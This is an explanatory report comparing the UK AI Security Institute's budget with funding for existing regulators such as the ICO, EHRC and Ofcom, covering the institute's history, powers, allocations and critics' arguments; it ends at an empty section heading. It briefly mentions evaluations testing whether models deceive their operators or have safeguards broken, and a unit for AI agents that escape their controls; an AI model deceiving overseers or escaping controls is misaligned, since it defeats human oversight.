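# Government AI safety institute budgets compared with funding for existing regulators

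## What are AI safety institutes and existing regulators, and who pays for them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without the power to fine a company or stop a release. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. The institutes concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Existing regulators enforce laws that were not written for AI but apply to organisations' use of it, such as data protection, equality, medicines and financial law. Most of their AI work concerns harms that AI systems already cause, namely discrimination, privacy breaches, fraud and sexual deepfakes.

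In Britain, critics object that ministers provided £100 million for the AI safety institute's predecessor, and more since, while regulators got far smaller sums for their AI work. Judging that objection requires knowing what the two kinds of body do and how British public funding works.

### What a safety institute can and cannot do

The UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gives it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, researchers, governments and the public. An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do. Staff might check whether the model helps an untrained person mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, whether a determined user can break its safeguards, or whether it deceives the people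 operating it. The 2023 plan also covered biased outputs and discrimination, which the government dropped as a focus in 2025. In October 2026 the AI minister said the institute had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. If its staff find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot fine the developer, ban the model or order a recall. They also cannot insist on seeing the model, because companies grant access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety,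 including the lack of a legal right of access and the lack of any power to halt deployment. The MPs were partly worried that nothing obliges a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

This may change under a clause the government proposed in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a narrower account, in which the aim is to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. The clause had not yet become law.

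The American counterpart also depends largely on voluntary agreements with developers. It began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a mix of safety institute and regulator because it evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that supply them.

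### The UK institute's four names

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes its first purpose as largely economic, building British capability in large general-purpose models and spreading their use. In June the government turned it towards safety under a new chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, and then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its research team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, while its work on AI in public services and on national AI capability stayed in the science department. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced the present name, AI Security Institute, in February 2025, saying it better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks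 and serious crime. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

### What a regulator does: the case of hiring tools

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, guesses each applicant's sex from their name, and lets a recruiter hide some of the results. Two British laws apply, and neither is about AI. Data protection law requires organisations to handle personal information fairly and accurately, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race or disability, including indirectly, through a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. A rejected applicant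 can go to an employment tribunal, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate the employer.

Tools much like this were already on the market when the ICO audited several providers. Some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name (ICO, 2024). The regulator instructed those providers to collect accurate information instead. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the providers accepted all of them in full or in part (ICO, *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment*, 2024). Many providers monitored their tools for accuracy and bias, but in some instances the auditors found no adequate accuracy testing (ICO, *AI in recruitment outcomes report*).

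Safety institutes work in a similar way, with experts who examine a product, find faults and recommend changes. But if a company refuses, the ICO can demand information, order it to stop using personal data in a particular way, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers knew this when they considered the ICO's recommendations, whereas a frontier AI developer that rejects a safety institute's advice faces no comparable penalty from the institute.

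Some regulators have weaker powers. The EHRC, for example, cannot fine anyone and has to go to court if an employer ignores its orders. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* inquiry (2023) that regulators differ greatly in their powers to make rules, gather information and enforce. He said regulators that rely on the courts cannot act swiftly.

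Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a later study of automated hiring, drew on evidence gathered from just over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that many of them were probably letting software make decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise it. The study cannot show how common the problem is, because it covered a tiny share of British employers and all of them had volunteered, which those with the worst practices had the least reason to do. Meanwhile, Parliament had loosened the law. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances, except where they involve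 especially sensitive data. The ICO now has to check whether employers apply the remaining safeguards, which is slower than enforcing a ban.

### The 2023 decision to rely on existing regulators

Britain has no single AI regulator because the government decided against one in March 2023. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a policy white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The principles cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Ministers gave them no legal force at first, arguing that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation, but expected to later place a legal duty on regulators to take them into account. A central government team would look out for risks and gaps.

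Ministers favoured this approach because they thought AI's risks depend on how it is used, and that the regulators who already knew each field would judge those risks best. Summarising a long article with a chatbot, for example, carries different risks from taking medical advice from it. Ritchie and colleagues trace the preference for regulating AI at the point of use back to 2018. They note that by 2022 the Alan Turing Institute had already identified the likely difficulties, including a lack of AI expertise among regulators and a shortage of resources.

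Witnesses made the same point to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023. Katherine Holden of techUK, a technology trade association, supported the white paper but said that the country had more than 95 regulators, that some had not thought about AI at all, and that the approach would need additional funding. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, was more doubtful. He argued that regulating AI close to the point of use works only if regulators have enough money and power and together cover every area that AI affects, and he thought Britain did not meet those conditions.

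The funding dispute follows from this choice. Ministers gave existing regulators the main job of governing AI in Britain, and within weeks announced £100 million for a taskforce that would not regulate anyone. Money for the regulators did not come until February 2024. But Birtwistle also told the peers that few regulators can reach the companies that develop general-purpose models, because the white paper is aimed mainly at those who use AI. The taskforce was studying that part of the industry, and more money would not by itself have extended the regulators' legal reach to it.

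### Who pays for the regulators

Some British regulators are funded by general taxation, through a grant or budget from central government. Others are levy-funded, meaning the organisations they regulate pay for them through fees or charges. Several are funded both ways.

| Regulator | Where it meets AI | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Personal data, automated decisions | Mainly organisations that handle personal data, through an annual fee; taxpayers cover some other duties, such as freedom of information |
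| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination by employers, services and public bodies | Taxpayers |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Market power, unfair treatment of consumers | Taxpayers |
| Ofcom | Online safety, broadcasting, telecoms | Mainly the companies it regulates, with part of the income from radio spectrum licences |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | AI in banking, insurance and investment | Financial firms |
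| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | AI in medical devices and medicines | Mostly industry fees, with some tax money |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | AI and machinery at work | Taxpayers and fees |

Regulators funded by levies face limits on how they raise and spend money. Ministers set the data protection fee in regulations, so the ICO cannot raise it alone, whereas the FCA sets its own fees after consulting the firms that pay them. A regulator must also spend levy money on the purpose for which it was collected, so a bank's fees to the FCA cannot fund a discrimination case at the EHRC. Regulators usually cannot fund themselves by fining more companies either, because most of the proceeds go to the Treasury.

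The institute is funded by taxes. If ministers cut its budget, they could in principle give the savings to the EHRC or the CMA, which are also tax-funded, but the money would have to move between departments. The FCA would normally receive none of it, because financial firms fund the FCA. The reorganisation that moved the institute into the Cabinet Office also moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity, the government unit that sponsors the EHRC, from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry.

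### How to read a budget figure

In an invented example, a minister announces £30 million for a new AI unit over three years. This is the headline figure, the total a government announces, which often covers several years or purposes. The department plans to give the unit £8 million for the first year, which is its allocation. The unit has trouble recruiting and spends £5 million. This is the outturn, the amount the accounts record as spent in the year. Comparing the £30 million with another body's yearly outturn would make the unit's spending that year look six times as large as it was.

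Research money also differs from running costs. Research money can go on scientists, experiments, computing and grants to universities. Running costs cover an organisation's day-to-day work, which for a regulator mostly means the salaries of caseworkers, investigators and lawyers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that the institute's money would come from the government's research and development budget, then due to reach £20 billion the following year. British accounting rules class most research and development as capital spending, alongside buildings and equipment, and a department needs the Treasury's permission to move capital money into its day-to-day budget. A minister who wanted to spend the institute's money on ICO caseworkers would therefore have needed that permission.

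Funding for an institute is additional if the government would not otherwise have spent the money on AI oversight or the regulators' work. Displacement occurs when other work loses money, staff or attention because the government funded the institute. Both can happen at once. If ministers paid for the invented unit by cancelling a telescope, the £30 million would be additional for AI oversight, but astronomers would lose the telescope. If ministers paid for it by withdrawing a planned grant to the EHRC, the regulator would bear the loss. The unit can also displace staff without changing any budget. If it hires a machine-learning specialist whom the ICO was about to appoint, the ICO keeps its money but has nobody to do the audit.

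## What did critics of British AI spending compare?

Critics of British AI spending mostly argued that regulators had too little money for the work ministers had given them. They compared regulators' funding with the size of that work, with safety spending in other industries or with the revenue of technology companies. Few compared it with the institute's budget, and the main critics wanted the institute to continue.

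### The equality commission asks for money

The EHRC made its request in June 2023, more than seven months before ministers offered regulators any extra money. It was responding to the white paper, under which regulators had 12 months to publish guidance on the five AI principles. That work was outside the EHRC's business plan and therefore unfunded, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI plans offer ‘inadequate’ human rights protection, says EHRC*. Baroness Falkner, who chaired the EHRC, said in its *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023) that the commission needed to scale up its operation to deal with AI and could not "do that without government funding". The EHRC has no fee it could raise instead. It also asked ministers to fund other regulators properly, including those for data protection, communications, competition and finance.

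Ministers had announced the £100 million taskforce two months earlier, but Falkner did not mention it, and she welcomed the government's focus on safe and responsible AI. The commission came closest to a comparison in a note at the foot of its press release, which cited the view of Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, that discrimination was a more pressing concern than human extinction. The commission did not use that view to make an argument about the taskforce's budget. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) welcomed the "significant Government resource" going into AI governance, but insisted that Britain also needed effective regulation at home.

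*£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (Tarran, 2024) describes two complaints in a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee report of 2 February 2024. The peers said the government had been too slow to equip regulators, and that relying on them would work only if they had enough resources and power. They also thought that people worried about catastrophic risk, often from the companies building the models, dominated the debate about AI safety, and that this distracted from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable outputs. They wanted more attention to near-term risks, such as cyber security and disinformation. The institute also studies cyberattacks, so the peers were not simply asking ministers to favour regulators over it.

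### What ministers announced in February 2024

Four days later the government published its response to the white paper consultation and announced several funding figures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave some of the figures in the response and the rest in a press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
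|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators | £10 million | Research and practical tools for handling AI in their own fields |
| Nine research hubs | £80 million | AI research in areas such as healthcare, chemistry and mathematics |
| Partnership with the United States | £9 million | Joint research on safe and responsible AI |
| 21 development projects | £19 million | Trustworthy AI products that businesses can adopt sooner |
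| Arts and humanities projects | £2 million | Defining responsible AI in education, policing and the creative industries |
| The AI Safety Institute | £100 million, committed earlier | Evaluating the risks of new AI models |

In the press release, ministers promised "over £100 million to support regulators and advance research and innovation on AI". This was accurate, but the regulators, though named first, were getting about a tenth of the money. Most of the rest went to the hubs, which would be at universities and would not investigate complaints or inspect companies. The department told TechCrunch that it had already awarded the hub money, which covered five years, in grants of £7.2 million to £10 million per hub. The regulators' fund did not yet exist, because officials were still working out how to run it.

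Some news outlets blurred the distinction between the £100 million total and the £10 million for regulators. Improve the News' *UK Announces £100M Investment in AI Regulation* said the whole sum would go on educating regulators about AI, but its own breakdown gave them £10 million. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* described £100 million for "the regulation of AI", though it mentioned the £10 million in the same passage. Anyone who read only the headline figure would have overestimated the regulators' new money tenfold. Other reporters were more careful. Andrews, in *UK DSIT lays out innovation-focused AI strategy*, wrote that the hubs and the American partnership would get most of the money. Computing's *Government pledges more than £100m of AI funding* warned that the headline total was a poor guide to what regulators would get.

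When MPs called the £10 million inadequate in May 2024, the department again cited the larger figure. It said it was improving regulators' skills as part of a wider £100 million package, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024).

Some of the criticism is also easy to misread because two different sums of £100 million were being discussed. One was the February package of research and regulatory money, and the other was the institute's initial funding, which was announced in 2023 and was not part of the package. The regulators' £10 million was, by coincidence, about a tenth of each. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesman in the Lords, was talking about the February package when he told PoliticsHome that £100 million was "a drop in the ocean". Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey seems to have meant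 the package too. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation* quotes him comparing the government's £100 million with the similar amount that Mistral, a French AI company, raised within four weeks of being founded. He wanted Britain to spend much more on AI, and was not comparing the institute with regulators.

Reports also differ on whether the February money was new. The department told TechCrunch that the money was new and came on top of the institute's £100 million, but PoliticsHome called it existing funding. Both could be right if the department funded new commitments from its existing budget, but neither outlet explains the difference.

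### What critics measured the £10 million against

The day after the announcement, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) described the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands". He meant that ministers had improved their ability to monitor AI risks without giving themselves the powers or resources to prevent harm or respond properly to it. The AI Safety Institute was one of the "eyes", though Birtwistle called it and the department's new risk-monitoring team a promising first step.

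He welcomed the £10 million but said it fell well short of the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. This compares a single fund for extra AI work with the yearly cost of whole safety systems, which explains some of the gap. He also pointed out that nobody regulated the use of AI across recruitment and employment, or in central government work such as tax and benefits. A bigger fund would not have created a regulator for these areas, and he wanted binding legislation as well as more money.

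Computing instead divided the £10 million by its count of 90 regulators, which gave about £111,000 each, and said this was unlikely to achieve much in such a complex field. But many of the 90 have little to do with AI, and the government had not proposed equal shares.

MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did a similar sum with fewer regulators in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. They divided the £10 million equally among the 14 regulators whom ministers had asked to publish their plans for AI. Each would get about £714,000, which the committee put at 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported UK turnover of a little over £8 billion in the year to June 2023. The MPs concluded that the £10 million was "clearly insufficient", particularly beside the UK revenues of leading AI developers. They asked the next government for more money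 and suggested that it consider a levy on the industry.

The committee's arithmetic is correct, but turnover is a poor guide to how much money regulators need. It gives a rough idea of what a company could spend on resisting an investigation, but not of how many investigators or data scientists a regulator should hire. Financial regulators manage without budgets on the scale of the banks' income. The institute's £100 million was also small by this measure, at about 1.2% of the same turnover, so the committee's figure cannot show that ministers divided the money wrongly between the institute and regulators.

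The committee had more direct evidence from the regulators, and it was mixed. Dame Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the MPs that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget cap flat in cash terms for many years, and that it would need new resources if ministers asked it to do more on AI. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, had heard from some regulators that tight budgets limited how quickly and widely they could respond to AI. Yet Ofcom, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority had told the MPs that they were well placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. This evidence supports the view that some regulators were stretched, but the MPs did not estimate what the extra work would cost.

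No critic in these reports and statements directly attacked the government for giving the institute £100 million and the regulators £10 million. A TechCrunch reporter came nearest on 6 February 2024, when she treated the 90:10 split between research hubs and regulators as a sign that ministers cared more about developing AI than about enforcing the law on it. She qualified this by noting that the government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce working on safety research, and later added that the February money came on top of it. The government's own press release listed the institute's £100 million alongside the new measures as evidence of how much it was doing, so the ten-to-one contrast between the institute and regulators is easy to draw from it.

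### Three separate complaints

Someone who quotes the two figures together could mean that regulators have too little money, that ministers have the wrong priorities, or that the institute took money regulators would otherwise have had. Each of these could be true without the others.

The EHRC, the Ada Lovelace Institute and both parliamentary committees all said that regulators had too little money. Their case does not depend on the AI Safety Institute, because without it the EHRC would still have had guidance to write and no budget for the work. Closing the AI Safety Institute would not by itself have provided that budget. To prove that regulators had too little, a critic would have to show what their AI work costs and how much of it they cannot afford.

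The complaint about priorities came mainly from the Lords committee. Birtwistle made a similar complaint to PoliticsHome, saying the government's approach was still too "narrowly focused" on the most advanced systems. The Commons committee was milder, writing that the possibility of AI threatening human existence should not be ignored, but that policy and regulation should concentrate mainly on the here and now. These critics were talking about attention and legislation as much as money, so a government could meet many of their demands by passing a law or widening a regulator's remit, without changing the institute's budget.

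None of these critics claimed that the institute had taken the regulators' money. The peers came closest, saying that the debate about catastrophic risk distracted from more immediate problems, but that claim concerned attention rather than funding. Showing that money had moved would require evidence that ministers had planned to give it to regulators and then changed their minds.

None of these critics asked ministers to cut the institute's funding. The Commons committee praised its "impressive and growing team" and urged the next government to keep helping it recruit. The MPs worried mainly that companies were reportedly withholding unreleased models from its testers. The peers wanted better safeguards at the institute and the department against regulatory capture, which is when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. Clement-Jones was the most dismissive of research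 spending in general. He told PoliticsHome that companies such as DeepMind had already set out the risks and that more research would not be "particularly helpful". He wanted enforceable rules instead.

Birtwistle's position had changed little by October 2025, when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that regulators still lacked resources and powers, and that the EHRC had described its funding as a limit on its ability to respond to AI. He complained that the institute had narrowed its work from safety to security and dropped algorithmic bias. His objection was that the institute was doing less about present harms, which does not imply that it should be smaller.

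### How ministers answered

Ministers presented the £10 million as a start. The department said it would "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told the Lords committee that the government was supporting regulators "not just with words but with actions", according to the UK Parliament's transcript. Tarran reports that she also assured the committee at that hearing that the government would keep track of what regulators needed. The department promised to use future public investment in AI research to help build regulators' skills but gave no figure, so in February 2024 it was unclear how much would follow the £10 million.

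Ministers also pointed out that regulators were working on AI before the new fund existed. The ICO had updated its guidance on AI and issued enforcement notices, and the Competition and Markets Authority had studied large general-purpose models. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024) quotes the government as saying that some regulators had the right expertise and others were less prepared. On this view, the £10 million was a top-up to existing budgets and not all the money regulators had for AI. That is a good answer to anyone who assumed otherwise, but a weaker one to the EHRC, which had said that its existing budget did not cover the new work, and to Ofcom, whose chief executive had said that more duties would require more money.

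Ministers justified their attention to the most advanced models by arguing that existing regulators covered them only in part. The department wrote that some regulators could enforce existing laws against the developers of general-purpose AI, but that these systems have too many uses to fit within any one regulator's remit, so some risks might go unaddressed. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed this admission in a comment issued with the government's press release. He also praised the government's concrete steps to support existing regulators, and did not present the two kinds of spending as in competition. Birtwistle agreed that there was a gap, telling the human rights committee in 2025 that the major weakness of British AI regulation was its failure to manage risk among the companies that build the technology.

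They disagreed about whether the institute could fill that gap for the time being without enforcement powers. Ministers said they would bring in binding rules, shaped with help from the institute's experts, once they understood the risks better. Birtwistle thought this might be "too little, too late", because organisations were already building AI into public services and daily life, and a law could take a year or more to pass. The Labour government elected in July 2024 agreed that the developers of the most powerful models needed binding rules. In January 2025 it promised to consult on them shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). When Birtwistle gave evidence that October, the consultation had not appeared, and he had heard rumours that ministers had delayed it until the following year.

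## How much has the UK institute received, and what does it buy?

In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, the body that became the institute. A foundation model is a large AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. The money was for more than safety. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce would invest it in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and that the first pilots in public services should start within six months.

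The main aims were economic, namely a "sovereign" national capability in these models and their wide use by businesses and public services. Safety was part of the plan from the start. Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety the greatest capability Britain could develop, partly for the commercial reason that she thought people and companies would adopt AI confidently only if they trusted it. Ministers did not divide the £100 million between safety and the other aims.

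### When the £100 million became safety money

By 18 June 2023, eight weeks later, ministers were giving safety much more weight. They had just appointed Ian Hogarth as chair, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed "vital AI safety research" first among the taskforce's jobs. The budget was still £100 million. The taskforce would concentrate on safety research in the months before the international summit that November. Hogarth said AI safety had been under-resourced while AI became more capable. Ministers still spoke of the opportunities, but the announcement no longer mentioned pilots in public services.

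The economic aims remained, however. On 19 September ministers told MPs that they had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. In the same statement, published by the UK Parliament as *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they described the £100 million as money to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI". The taskforce's staff were to develop safety research, strengthen national AI capability and put frontier models to use in the public sector.

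The research team split off as the AI Safety Institute in November, and by February 2024 ministers listed the whole £100 million as the institute's. Some of it may have paid for the taskforce's other work before the split, but the announcements don't give the amount. The institute and its predecessor therefore received at most £100 million from this first commitment, and the amount spent on safety could be lower.

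### The yearly budget

The April 2023 announcement did not break down the taskforce's funding by year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published yearly figures on 30 October 2025 in a plan for its research and development budget (DSIT, 2025). British financial years run from April to March, so 2025/26 ended in March 2026.

| Financial year | Amount for the institute | Kind of figure |
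|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 and 2024/25 | Some or all of the initial £100 million | Headline figure, not split by year |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | Allocation |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | Allocation |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | Allocation |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | Allocation |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | Allocation |

The table leaves out the £120 million that ministers announced in October 2026, because it is unclear which years that money belongs to.

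These figures show what ministers planned to give the institute, not what it spent. The institute began with no research staff, so in its first year it may well have spent much less than £50 million, which is an even split of the first £100 million over two years. DSIT also warned that the later figures were a guide and might not match actual spending. The department intended to move some money between years, reallocate money when a programme underspent, and cut programmes that were not delivering what it expected, any of which could have raised or lowered the institute's funding.

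The four allocations from 2026/27 add up to £240 million. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had already announced that total in her Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme published in January 2025. The £2 billion was also to fund a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing power for researchers, and to provide up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. Adding the June and October announcements together would count the same £240 million twice.

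### A flat budget buys less each year

DSIT described the £240 million as enough "to maintain current operations". In cash, however, the institute's annual allocation falls by £6 million, or 9%, after 2025/26, to £60 million in each of the next four years. If inflation ran at 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16% less than the 2025/26 allocation. The institute's buying power would fall further if pay for AI researchers rose faster than other prices.

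The department gave no reason for the initial drop. The 2025/26 figure may have included one-off costs, in which case £60 million could have kept the existing work going at first. Keeping it going for four years would have required the institute to find savings, for example by automating some of its testing.

Most of the department's other research programmes did better. The plan covers nine organisations and programmes, and the institute gets the least, £240 million, or about 0.4% of the £55.4 billion total. It is the only one whose cash budget is the same in all four years. UK Research and Innovation, which funds most publicly supported research in Britain, rises from £9.2 billion to nearly £10 billion over the same period. Until autumn 2026, ministers were therefore planning to let the institute's budget shrink slowly in real terms.

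### The £120 million announced in October 2026

A new chancellor, John Healey, changed that plan shortly before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), issued on 24 October, promised "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute". The money is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The standards work suggests that ministers wanted the institute to do more and were not only offsetting inflation. Twelve days earlier the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the institute would take a significant role in shaping the common understanding of such standards.

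The new money appears to be on top of the £240 million, since the Treasury called it "additional" and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) called it "extra". But the Treasury's description of the award did not mention the £240 million or say which years the new money covers. The same statement did give a yearly figure for another item, £10 million for studying how AI will change jobs.

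The institute's yearly budget depends heavily on the missing dates. If the money is a top-up spread evenly from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the institute would get an extra £40 million a year, raising its annual allocation from £60 million to £100 million. If all of it arrives by March 2030, the institute will have £360 million over the four years, 50% more than planned. Spread over six years, the top-up would add £20 million a year, which would still more than reverse the real-terms fall at 2% inflation. Ministers could also revise the later years' budgets, since the government is planning another spending review, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026).

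The £120 million was part of a far larger package, much of which was for security. Reuters put the total at around £600 million on 24 October, and four days later Koopman (2026), in City AM's *Budget 2026*, put it at more than £700 million. The later total included measures that Reuters didn't list, such as a new unit to deal with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision).

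| Security measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI in cyber defence | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit, for AI agents that escape their intended controls | £40 million |
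| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils | £24 million |

The institute gets a quarter of the £479 million in this table. The rest of the package includes investment in British AI companies, a chip design academy and money for regional mayors. Reuters lists no grant to existing regulators, though the Cyber Shield money covers early planning for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

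OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models. The credits are not public spending, and they are for the laboratory, not the institute. The agent unit may be harder to separate from the institute. Koopman lists its £40 million as a separate item, but the institute was already working on part of the same problem. It was examining with the National Cyber Security Centre how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

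### What the money buys

The institute competes with AI companies for the small group of specialists who can test the most advanced models. The taskforce began hiring in the summer of 2023. By September it had appointed Yarin Gal, an Oxford researcher, as its first research director and set up a research team to work alongside its civil servants. Its outside advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Three years later, Narayan said the institute had more than a hundred technical experts.

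That number allows a rough estimate of how much of the budget goes on specialist pay. As an illustration, if the institute employed 120 technical experts at £150,000 a year each, including pension and employer's taxes, they would cost £18 million, or 30% of a £60 million allocation. The rest would have to cover other staff, computing, contracts and grants. Specialist pay would take a larger share if the institute had many more experts or paid them more, but the calculation suggests that a large part of the budget goes on other things.

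Computing is another cost. Testers may have to run a model thousands of times to learn how often it does something dangerous, and some experiments involve training or altering models. Some of the equipment may not appear in the institute's budget. The original £100 million was in addition to about £900 million for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, and the taskforce was to help decide how to use that larger sum. If the institute's researchers use national machines, at least some of the cost comes out of other budgets, and the institute's allocation is less than the full cost of its work.

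The institute also pays for research outside government. One of its grant programmes, the Challenge Fund, has £5 million for work on problems such as preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a limit of £200,000 per project, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. The fund equals about 8% of the institute's allocation for 2025/26. Such grants let the institute draw on researchers it could not hire, but they do not add to its own staff.

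In 2023 the taskforce also formed partnerships with AI companies and non-profit groups, which were to advise it on national security and help it assess wider risks to society. Leading AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. This access is voluntary, so a larger budget would let the institute test models more thoroughly but would not oblige companies to provide them.

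In October 2026 the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with leading developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office said it was working on AI agents because a major incident could develop faster and spread further than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Preparing for such an incident will require new expertise, and the institute may have to pay for some of it from the same allocation as its testing.

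### Which department now holds the budget

The institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since the reorganisation of July 2026, which also moved responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector there. In June 2025 it was still a directorate of the science department. The department's most senior civil servant was the taskforce's accounting officer in 2023, the official who answers to Parliament for how public money is spent.

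The Cabinet Office's new AI Taskforce is a different body from the 2023 taskforce. It drives the government's overall AI strategy, including the use of AI for economic growth and public services, and its budget should not be added to the institute's.

The move also makes the institute's spending harder to follow. The allocations to 2029/30 come from the research plan of a department that no longer exists, and most of that department's science work went to the business ministry rather than the Cabinet Office. Checking the £60 million for 2026/27 against actual spending will probably require the accounts of more than one department, because the institute moved about four months into the financial year.

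## How much can British regulators spend on AI?

The AI Security Institute works only on AI, so its whole allocation counts as AI spending. Regulators spend most of their money on other things, and their AI spending is hard to separate out. For example, when an ICO investigator examines an AI hiring tool, the work is a data protection case, and the accounts combine the investigator's salary with those of other staff.

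The six regulators in this table are very different sizes. Only the EHRC's budget is an exact figure, and the others show rough scale.

| Regulator | Yearly budget | Who pays | What is known of its AI staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | £17.157 million (2025/26) | Taxpayers | 20 to 25 people part-time (2023); about £160,000 besides salaries (2022/23) |
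| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Under or around £100 million | Mainly fees from organisations that handle personal data | A government grant to study wider testing of new products |
| Ofcom | Low hundreds of millions | Mainly the companies it regulates | About 60 AI and machine learning experts (2026) |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Low hundreds of millions | Taxpayers | A share in an £800,000 grant for a digital library of rules |
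| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Several hundred million | Financial firms | A share in the same £800,000 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Low hundreds of millions | Mostly industry fees, some tax money | Government funding for AI tools that help its experts |

A regulator's total budget is a poor guide to its AI spending. The FCA's budget is more than twenty times the EHRC's, but the FCA has to use it to supervise the whole financial industry. The staff figures are more useful, though they come from different years and count different things.

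### What the EHRC spent on AI

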